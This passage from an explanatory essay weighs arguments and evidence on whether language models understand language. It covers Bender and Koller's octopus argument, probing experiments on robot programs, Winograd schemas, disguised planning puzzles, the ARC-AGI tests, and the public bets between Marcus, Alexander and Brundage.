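Bender and Koller consider a possible counterexample. Researchers had trained translation systems on separate texts in two languages, without any translations. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as ones trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding.

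Ruth faced the same choice when the model solved her lift puzzles. Bender and Koller would continue to deny that the system understands, and would give up the necessity premise for translation. They said so before the result was in, which most critics don't do. But their position means that no level of success at translation could count against their view.

It also weakens their other examples. If a system can translate accurately without understanding, it might also be able to comment usefully on a catapult without understanding. They could answer that translation turns one form into another, while advice about a catapult depends on how ropes and coconuts behave. But O's advice is also form produced in response to form, so they would need to explain why text can't reflect how ropes and coconuts behave.

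Translation without examples even casts some doubt on the photograph prediction. The system has to match two bodies of data that nobody has connected for it, which it can do only if their patterns are similar. If the patterns in English text also resembled those in photographs closely enough, a system might match words to pictures in the same way. Experiments would have to determine whether they do.

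### Which systems the claim covers

Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. This includes GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 but not most current chatbots, which are trained further after pretraining. Bender and Koller say their arguments do not apply to a system trained on reading-comprehension tests, because the answers specify how pieces of text relate in meaning, and a good enough network might learn some aspects of meaning from them. They also mention records of whether a conversation succeeded as a useful signal about how people use language. The ratings that developers collect for chatbots are a similar signal. So Ruth can't explain a current chatbot's trouble with lifts just by citing this paper.

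Bender and Koller narrow the claim further when they discuss unit tests. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub code contains such tests, and Bender and Koller agreed that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from them. They added that the learner would have to be "equipped by its human developer" to recognise and interpret unit tests, and would then have "partial grounding", meaning some connection to what lies outside the text.

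This concession matters a great deal because ordinary writing is full of similar pairs. A sum printed with its answer gives the correct result of an addition, just as a unit test gives the correct output of a program. If such pairs count as grounding, GPT-2 had some grounding too, and the argument no longer shows that it couldn't learn to add. If they don't count, unit tests shouldn't either, and a model trained on everything in GitHub would be a fair test of the Java prediction.

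Bender and Koller could still argue that a developer must equip the learner. *To Dissect an Octopus* gives a reason to doubt this. In a Java unit test, the text "assertEquals(f(x)," usually comes just before the value of f(x). A model has to work out that value to predict what comes next, and nobody needs to tell it what a unit test is.

### A model trained on robot programs

Jin and Rinard (2023) tested this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version had no loops or conditions, only five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands, ran each on five random grids, and wrote out the starting and final grids as text, followed by the program. They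 then trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict this text token by token. The text never included the intermediate grids.

Jin and Rinard tested the model on 10,000 new sets of grids. For each set, it had to write a program that would turn every starting grid into its final grid. Its success rate was about 10% halfway through training, 25% three-quarters of the way through, and 92.4% at the end.

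They also tested whether the model kept track of the robot as it wrote. They trained probes, small separate networks, to work out three facts from the model's internal activity after each command: the robot's position relative to its starting point, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The most powerful probe averaged 82.3% accuracy over the three. Over the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose closely in step with the model's success at writing programs.

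A probe might do well because the model's activity contains only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far, and the probe has learned to carry out the commands itself. To rule this out, Jin and Rinard left the model's activity as it was and changed what the commands meant. In one version they swapped left and right. In another they changed all five commands, so that "move", for example, turned the robot left. They then trained new probes to track the robot under the new meanings. If the activity contained only the grid and the commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones, because the same list of commands can be carried out equally well under any set of meanings. The new probes did worse in every case.

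| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Swapping left and right lowered the most powerful probe's score by less than two points, which would be weak evidence by itself. But a small drop makes sense, because the swap only mirrors the robot's path unless something is in the way, and a probe can learn to reverse that. The drops of 6 to 12 points in the last column are more convincing.

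Jin and Rinard also checked whether the model was recalling grids from its training data. No training program had fewer than six commands, so the model had never seen where a robot ends up after one to five. The probes could still recover the robot's state at those points. The most powerful probe's accuracy on the robot's position fell steadily from 93% after one command to 63% after eight. One would expect this decline if the model follows the program step by step and its errors add up, although Jin and Rinard also found signs of some recall.

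In a further experiment, the researchers blanked out the final grids and had the model read a given program instead of writing its own, which is closer to asking it to run the program. The most powerful probe then identified the robot's state one command earlier with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 77.7% when all five commands had new meanings. Swapping left and right made almost no difference, so this evidence is weaker.

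The experiment doesn't refute the Java prediction, because every program came with sample inputs and outputs. Since the programs were random, the model could have learned little or nothing from the code alone about what the commands do, much as in the example of the robot with three commands. It does refute the idea that a developer has to equip a model to use such samples. Jin and Rinard only trained theirs to predict the next token, though they laid out every example in the same order, whereas material on GitHub has no such consistent layout.

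They also cite a proof by William Merrill and colleagues that no learner could get the meaning of certain programs from text. The proof relies on strong assumptions that their own set-up doesn't satisfy. So there can be gaps that no amount of text would fill, but whether real text leaves such gaps depends on what it contains.

### Colours and sizes

Colour is a harder case for a text-only learner than a robot on a grid is, because nobody can write a colour down. *To Dissect an Octopus* imagines that O has learned from the cable how all the colour words rank from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these terms refer to. When he climbs onto the island, A shows him what light, warm and saturated colours look like. O can now pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it to him. The essay concludes that he learned the word partly underwater and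 partly on land.

Real models seem to have learned something like O's rankings. Jin and Rinard report a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that pretrained language models' representations of colour words line up with CIELAB, a map of colours based on human perception. But *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data* (2022) found weaknesses in how language models order things by size and intensity. Both results concern models from 2022 or earlier. Many newer models are less suitable for testing this question because they were also trained on images, which may be where they learned about colour or size.

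If text gives a model the relations between colours but not the colours themselves, a critic can predict that a text-only model will do well on questions about which of two colours is lighter. The critic can also predict that the model will do no better than chance at naming what is in view of a camera connected to it without further training. These predictions are testable, but they give no reason to expect mistakes in ordinary written answers.

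### What Bender and Koller said afterwards

*To Dissect an Octopus* quotes part of an online chat in which Bender and Koller discussed their claim at the 2020 conference where they presented the paper. Bender said that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could combine it with the structure of text and "get a long ways", though she didn't say that such systems exist. Koller still predicted that a text-only system would fail, saying that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" what it hasn't learned.

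The word "eventually" makes this prediction impossible to refute, because however many tests a system passes, a more sensitive one may still come. When OpenAI asked people to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones, they were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Bender responded that "a human's capabilities extend far beyond generating journalistic prose". That is true, but she could say something similar about any single test. The prediction can be refuted only when it specifies a test, as it did with three plus five.

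Bender also said in the chat that the point of the octopus was "what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input", not whether he could fool A. She has kept to the argument since, and the slides from a course she taught at the University of Washington after ChatGPT came out include the talk on Bender and Koller's paper. If the octopus is only there to show what the training data lack, then a model that gives good advice about bears doesn't count against the argument. But then GPT-2's bad advice isn't evidence for it either, although the appendix presents that advice as a sign that GPT-2 didn't know what the words meant.

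## The view that well-built problems expose a lack of understanding

Bender and Koller said that a text-only system would fail a sensitive enough test, but they didn't build one. Other researchers have tried to, on the principle that understanding lets people handle problems they haven't met before. A student who has memorised the worked examples in a textbook can repeat them, but has to understand the method to do an exercise the teacher has just made up. A machine that does well on a test without understanding must be recalling the answers, guessing or using some other shortcut, and a careful designer can block each of these. If a system still does well, the best explanation is that it understands, whereas if it does badly on questions that people find easy, the best explanation is that it doesn't.

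On this view, the designer has to make the necessity premise true by building the right test. Ruth can't just declare that lift puzzles require understanding, but she might be able to write some that do. The view applies to any system, however its developers trained it, so unlike Bender and Koller's argument it covers current chatbots. Its weakness is that designers can block only the shortcuts they have thought of.

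### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of this kind in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine can avoid questions by joking or changing the subject. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern developed the idea the following year in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Each question is short and has two possible answers. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big", and the question is what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "small" replaces "big".

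The changed word is meant to defeat shortcuts. Suppose a program always chooses the noun nearest to "it", or always chooses the trophy because the sentence mentions it first. It will give the same answer for both versions, so it will get one right and the other wrong. The test includes only one version of each pair, picked at random, so the program will average 50%. To do better, it has to use the changed word. The designers thought it could do that only by working out what was going on, in this case that a thing won't fit if it is too big or if its container is too small.

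The designers also ruled out pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away. If some women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a reader can tell that "they" aren't the pills without following the sentence. If a racing car passes a bus because "it" was going so fast, a reader can guess that "it" is the car because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. The designers wanted questions to be "Google-proof", so that searching a huge collection of text would not help. Their model was a sentence that Terry Winograd published in 1972, in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" are the councillors, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" are the demonstrators.

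Levesque and colleagues said beforehand what a pass would mean. The strongest form of their claim was that a machine that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred the weaker claim that such a machine is behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. No machine's success could refute the weaker claim, because it is about people. Two other claims in their paper were easier to refute. They believed that a system would need commonsense knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else to pass, and they called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could flip the answer in Winograd's example.

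People get about 95% of the questions right. At the only contest, in 2016, six programs attempted 60 similar questions about pronouns, taken from published writing, and the best got 58%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2018, programs built on BERT did no better on one version of the test than always giving the most common answer. In 2019, the best score on a standard set of 273 sentences rose to 72.5% in May and 90.1% in November, and programs later came close to human scores on every version. The successful programs were pretrained language models, often trained further on large numbers of similar sentences.

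Some of the questions were weaker than the designers intended. Another team found that simple word statistics could solve 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. This can't explain much of the result. Even if a program answered all 37 correctly from word statistics alone, it would still need to get about 89% of the others right to score 90.1%. Yanai Elazar and colleagues identified more serious problems, including lenient scoring and knowledge of the answers that had leaked into the training data. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models fell significantly.

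Leaks matter a great deal for a test like this. Levesque and colleagues dismissed Searle's argument because they thought a system without understanding could hardly produce such complex behaviour and still fit in the universe. Shieber's calculation supports them for open conversation. But the answers to 273 two-choice questions fit in 273 bits, or about 34 bytes. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 and kept them unpublished, so a high score on those would be much better evidence of understanding.

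Kocijan and colleagues, who included two of the test's three original designers, accepted that programs had largely beaten it, but concluded that solving Winograd schemas "is not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". They gave up the necessity premise and still denied that the programs had common sense, partly because language models in 2022 often gave nonsensical answers to other questions. This is independent evidence, though about models that are now old. They also pointed out that a hundred or so schemas touch on few of the subjects that common sense covers. That was equally true in 2012, when the designers expected that a system with enough knowledge to solve the schemas would know a lot more.

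Others had expected the bet to fail. Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in a 2011 email that the contest would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and do nothing to solve the problem of understanding. At a conference in 2012, another researcher asked the designers whether a pass would, by itself, convince them that a system was intelligent. They answered no in 2022. That answer would have been more convincing in 2012, although whether people may fairly change their minds after a pass is a separate question.

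### Planning puzzles with disguised words

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced nearly all the meaningful words in a problem. They started from Blocksworld, an old exercise in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. In a sample item from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), an orange block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to put the blue block on the orange one. A correct plan is to unstack the orange block, put it down, pick up the blue block and stack it on the orange one.

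A model could produce such a plan by imitating the many descriptions of stacking in its training data. To prevent this, the group renamed every action and fact but kept the rules the same, and called the result Mystery Blocksworld. In the "deceptive" version, the new names are ordinary words with misleading meanings, so "pick up" might become "attack" and "is on top of" might become "craves". In the other version, the names are random. The model still gets a full description of what each action requires and changes. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) presents this as a test of whether models reason abstractly or rely on what the action names suggest.

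The first models almost always failed when the names were changed. When the researchers asked for the shortest plan in the version with deceptive names, GPT-3 found it for none of 600 problems, and a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions found it for eight. GPT-4 only had to find a plan that worked, but it solved just 26 of 600 problems with deceptive names and 12 with random ones. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests from the same group that was later updated with GPT-4's results, concludes that the models' success on ordinary Blocksworld was probably pattern matching, because reasoning "should have been robust" to a change of names.

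In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. The group gave it the same problems, which involve three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model, and 52.8% of the deceptive ones. Since the group had already published that disguise, o1-preview might have seen it in training, so they made a new one out of random strings. On those problems o1-preview's score fell to 37.3%, and earlier models solved none.

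The new disguise is the kind of check Ruth needs when she suspects a leak. Familiarity with the old names may explain some of the fall from 52.8% to 37.3%, but the group also changed the prompt format, so it is hard to say how much. The 37.3% is more informative, because nobody arrives at a correct ten-step plan by luck and the model could not have seen these strings before. But a planner that worked purely from the rules would not lose more than half its score when the names changed. Neither "it reasons" nor "it matches patterns" predicted a result in between. These scores are also two years old, so they are poor evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

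*PlanBench* argues that failure would show a model wasn't reasoning, which doesn't commit the group to saying that a model which passes is reasoning. After seeing o1's results, they credited it with a big improvement and put it in a new category, "large reasoning models", but they kept their view of the older kind. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) they wrote that they continued to believe planning can't be "generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone". This is a claim about a method, so a success by o1 would refute it only if o1 works by retrieval. The claim allows that some language models can plan, which many people would have taken the group to be denying.

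The same paper compares o1 with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, rather than with people. Fast Downward solves all 600 disguised problems in about a quarter of a second each. Few people would say that it understands blocks or anything else, so solving Mystery Blocksworld can't require understanding in any rich sense. The test can still serve its original purpose of showing something about how a model solves the ordinary version. Human scores would help here too, because people would probably also do worse when "pick up" became "attack". If they did, a drop in a model's score would not by itself show that it lacked something they have.

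### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. A program can become very good at chess or Go by playing millions of games, but someone who picks up a new card game in two rounds has shown an ability to learn quickly that the program has not. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison therefore has to account for what each system knew at the start and how much practice it had.

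He published a test with the paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, every input has a closed ring of blue cells, and every output is the same grid with the inside of the ring filled in red. The new grid has two rings, so the solver should fill both. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second version, explains that the tasks assume only basic knowledge that people share, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and a handful of examples is too few for the usual statistical learning.

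The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. The table compares people with early and recent machines.

| Test | People | Early machine score | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 30 seconds per task on average | about 20% (best contest entry, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | every task solvable, in about 300 seconds on average | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
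| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | at least two people solved each game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% adapted set-up, 70.3% standard |

The figures for people come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except for the 70.3%, which Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The foundation's frequent claim that people can solve 100% of the tasks in the newer tests doesn't mean that a typical person gets full marks. Ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it, though for many games six or more did.

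The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as they grew larger, until OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 arrived in late 2024. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation took this as a sign that reasoning models had some "fluid intelligence", the ability to deal with really new problems, and added that models which don't reason before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The foundation therefore drew conclusions from the models' success as well as their failure.

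It also partly withdrew this credit. Scores on the second version rose quickly, and by December 2025 ARC Prize had measured 37.6% for the best commercial model. The foundation came to believe that leading models had in effect practised for both tests, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on those that work. After enough of this training, the private test puzzles are no longer very new to the model. As evidence, the foundation cited Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC's files use those numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

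This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show that Gemini would have failed without that training. Familiarity is still a more serious objection to a high score on ARC than on most tests, because Chollet's definition of intelligence counts practice against a system. If two systems reach 95% and one has practised on a million similar puzzles, the other is more intelligent by his definition.

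### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a test that should be harder to practise for. The solver plays a series of small games on a 64 by 64 grid without instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the solver learned in earlier ones. The 25 public games are easier than the private ones and deliberately different from them.

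If a person needs h moves to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating people. A model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1%. The foundation said in advance that an AI system would beat the test if it matched people's efficiency on private games it had never seen. At the launch in March 2026, the four best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

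In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% in an adapted one, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the adapted set-up, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Its notes contained its own shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its planned moves. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, raised the scores to 70.3% and 100%.

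The gap between the set-ups comes from what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished all six levels of a game with these two settings on. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard.

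ARC Prize reports both scores. It uses the standard set-up to compare companies on equal terms, and thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The adapted set-up seems fairer for comparing models with people, though, because human players didn't forget their reasoning after every move. The 30 points that GPT-6.2 Astra loses in the standard set-up are weak evidence that it fails to understand the games, since it can play them all when it keeps its reasoning.

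Some changes to the set-up, however, give the model outside help. The foundation had researchers study three of the public games and then build software around Claude Opus 4.6. With this software, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game the researchers hadn't seen and stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such software adds its designers' own ideas about how to play. The same caution applies to the system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), which combines an openly available model with a great deal of engineering for these particular tests. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder credits the combination of many design choices rather than any single one.

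The foundation had also expected that even a system that finished the games would need many more moves than people do, but it reported that leading models usually play about as efficiently as a person once they have figured out how a game works. This is an unusually clear case of test designers reporting that their own prediction about machines was false.

Astra's result still leaves part of Chollet's definition untested. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves made in the game, not thinking time or what the model learned in training. The foundation calls this choice "opinionated", and other measures would give different results. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while human players received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Developers may also have trained their models on similar invented games between March and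 September. The foundation can't rule this out by keeping its own games private, because it can't inspect a company's training data.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that full marks would not be "proof of achieving AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It maintained this position in September, calling Astra's result a milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models who co-wrote the 2022 review of Winograd schemas, responded similarly. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result impressive and welcomed the model's use of explicit symbols to represent a game. He asked how robust this ability was and expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

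The foundation was more careful than Levesque and colleagues, because it ruled out the strong conclusion before any model passed. But it has never said that passing any particular test would be enough. It defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and uses each test to measure the gap that remains. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027. Its claim that a gap remains can still be refuted. To support that claim, the foundation has to keep finding tasks that people learn easily and the best models don't, and a model mastered the last set in only about six months.

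## The view that repeated failed predictions count against the claim

Machines have beaten the Winograd schemas and the ARC puzzles, and each time the designers said that something was still missing. They may be right, but since the first computers, people have been naming things that machines would never do, and machines have gone on to do many of them. Some observers therefore give little weight to the next such claim, even before anyone tests it. They can do this without a theory of understanding because they rely on the record of earlier claims.

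### Turing's list

Turing answered such claims in 1950, under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". The critic grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but insists that nobody will ever make one do X. Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

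Turing wrote that people usually offered no support for these statements, and he thought they had reached them by generalising. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, each useless outside one narrow purpose, concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits people had noticed came from the machines' small storage capacity, which was about to change. Until recently, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

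Turing also expected that a demonstration would often fail to persuade critics, because they tend to find the method "really rather base" once someone describes how a machine could do one of the things on the list. A crude method can be a good reason to deny intelligence, as Block's lookup table shows. But a critic who finds every method base is no longer making a claim about what machines can do.

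### Marcus's prompts and Alexander's reruns

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a set of sentences that GPT-2 had continued badly. One described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Another was about a person who grew up in Hamburg, and GPT-2 gave their fluent language as English. Marcus concluded that such systems have "no real sense of time, or place, or causality" and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

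That August, he and Ernest Davis published a similar critique of GPT-3. In one of their prompts, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw.

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave some of these prompts to a later version of GPT-3. Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, he counted five to seven right, depending on how strict the grading was. In the new completions, there were three trophies and the person from Hamburg spoke German. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, he counted four and a half right. In the new completions, the drinker took a sip to see whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste, and the table's legs were removed. He gave half a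 point for the prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers and a stylish bathing suit, because the lawyer still wore the bathing suit to court but the completion added that this would not normally be appropriate. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found that it hadn't.

He described a cycle that he thought had happened several times. A company releases an impressive AI system. A critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and says that they require true intelligence, whereas the system only matches patterns. Within a few years a bigger pattern-matcher does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. The cycle continued in 2023, when *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 could do 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained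 GPT-4 on those problems. Another reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

Alexander blamed some of the remaining failures on the questions. GPT-3 answered that someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish, but he pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English. When he asked instead for the person's most likely first language, GPT-3 answered English. This is the kind of rescue that Ruth attempted when she blamed leaked answers, and it is legitimate because he tested it. He was more generous to GPT-3 on a question about keys left in a pub, which he had to reword twice before it answered that they were still there.

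### How much the reruns prove

Rerunning only the failures, as Alexander did, overstates the improvement, because a model's answers can vary between runs and some failures will be corrected the second time even if the model hasn't changed. Davis and Marcus (2022) report in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that the original model passed 71 of their 157 tests (45%), failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. In the extreme case, where every question has the same 45% chance of being answered correctly on every run, an unchanged model would get nearly three of the six rerun questions right. The real figure is probably lower, because some questions are consistently harder than others, but a fair comparison would rerun the successes too.

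In a reply that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up". But he saw "no reason whatsoever" to think that the underlying problem had gone away.

How far a success should lower someone's confidence depends on what they expected. Suppose Ruth thinks the next model has a 10% chance of passing a task if language models lack something the task requires, and a 50% chance otherwise. A pass divides the odds on her claim by five. If she started at even odds, passes on three unrelated tasks would lower them to 1 to 125. Fifteen passes by one model on similar questions count for much less than fifteen passes on separate tests. If Ruth says instead that a lack of understanding never made failure on these tasks more likely, a pass doesn't change the odds. But neither does a failure, so Marcus's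 examples were never evidence of the problem they were meant to illustrate.

These successes count most against the necessity premise. If the tasks did not require understanding, the critics misjudged which tasks do, and their next choice of task deserves less trust, even if they are right that models understand nothing.

Alexander imagined an improved version of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. If you said "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation, the old ELIZA would reply as if the conversation had just begun, while the new one would ask why you were saying it. Someone who had complained about the old program could still correctly say that the new one had nothing like human intelligence. So a program can have a long series of mistakes corrected and still lack something fundamental. Alexander concluded only that none of Marcus's examples had revealed such a lack.

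His own forecast was also an induction. He called himself "a dumb pattern-matcher" who could only hope that the future would resemble a few past cases. Turing's warning applies here too, because the trend could end if whatever has been improving the models stops working. To know how often claims that "AI can't do X" turn out to be wrong, one would also need to count the claims that haven't been refuted, which attract less attention than the refuted ones.

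### A bet about pictures

*My Bet* takes its name from a wager about DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that draws pictures from descriptions. In 2022 it tended to draw the right things in the wrong arrangement, such as lipstick on an astronaut when the prompt asked for it on a fox. A reader called Vitor thought this happened because the system couldn't understand anything that required "an actual internal world model". Alexander thought a slightly better language model would solve most of the problem, and they bet $100.

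*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

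| Date | System | Prompts right, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3, on Alexander's own count |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 |

Alexander claimed victory after three months but had to withdraw the claim when professional image raters disagreed. Without rules and outside judges, he would have counted a failure as a success. Branwen confirmed the final result.

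The terms were easier than they look. A system that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have about a 65% chance of at least one good picture per prompt, and so about a 77% chance of winning. But Alexander reports that ChatGPT 4o did much better than that, getting all five scenes right on the first try. He also gave it a harder scene, in which a fox wearing lipstick holds a basketball and reads a newspaper while the raven on its shoulder holds a key. The model couldn't get this one quite right.

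### The critics' reply

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that this showed AI had mastered "image compositionality", as Alexander had written it would. Image compositionality means getting a whole right by combining its parts correctly. Success on five prompts doesn't establish that, particularly when the prompts had been public for three years and a developer could have trained on thousands of similar ones. Marcus said he had stayed out of the bet for this reason. He had argued in 2022 that the important question is whether the general kind of failure persists, not whether a given sentence still produces it.

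He also reported new failures. When he asked ChatGPT 4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such cases in under an hour. He blamed "limitations inherent in LLMs" (large language models) and predicted that people would easily find more at the end of 2027.

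The point about public prompts is a good one, but Marcus himself supplied some evidence against it. He reports that ChatGPT 4o got one nightclub scene right, in which a scientist had to hold a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. That prompt is about as complicated as the ones in the bet and wasn't one of them. The stage scene is harder because it has more characters and several of them have the wrong number of parts, so a system that can combine ordinary things might still fail.

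Alexander explained such failures differently. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected the problem to disappear when a system could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. If he is right, working in stages should fix most of the errors, whereas it should help much less if the limits are inherent in language models. Researchers could test this, and would learn more from it than from another list of successes or failures.

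### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses: $2,000 if Marcus loses, $20,000 if Brundage does. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

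An ordinary adult can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game within hours. Others include writing legal briefs without inventing cases, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The hardest are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, and the systems can't be ten completely separate programs.

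The bet still has more than a year to run. In early January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that estimate is now old. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, judged this prediction correct and said that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks.

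The result will be weak evidence about understanding, whoever wins. A system that completed the other seven tasks would still need to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery to reach eight, and very few people could do that. If Brundage loses because no model wrote a great novel, it won't follow that models can't understand novels. The judges' decisions on the individual tasks will be more informative than the total.

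### Lakatos on revisions

Both sides have revised their claims as results came in. In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good revisions from bad ones. He described science as a contest between research programmes. Each has a hard core of ideas that its supporters won't give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Every programme does this, so a change isn't a fault in itself. Lakatos called a change progressive if it leads to new predictions that people would not otherwise expect and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only explains away what has already happened.

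The last requirement goes further than Popper's. Proposing Vulcan was an acceptable way to rescue Newton's theory by Popper's standard, but unlike Neptune, it added nothing to the success of Newton's programme. Lakatos also judged a whole series of revisions rather than a single one, and he accepted that a programme could do badly for years and then recover.

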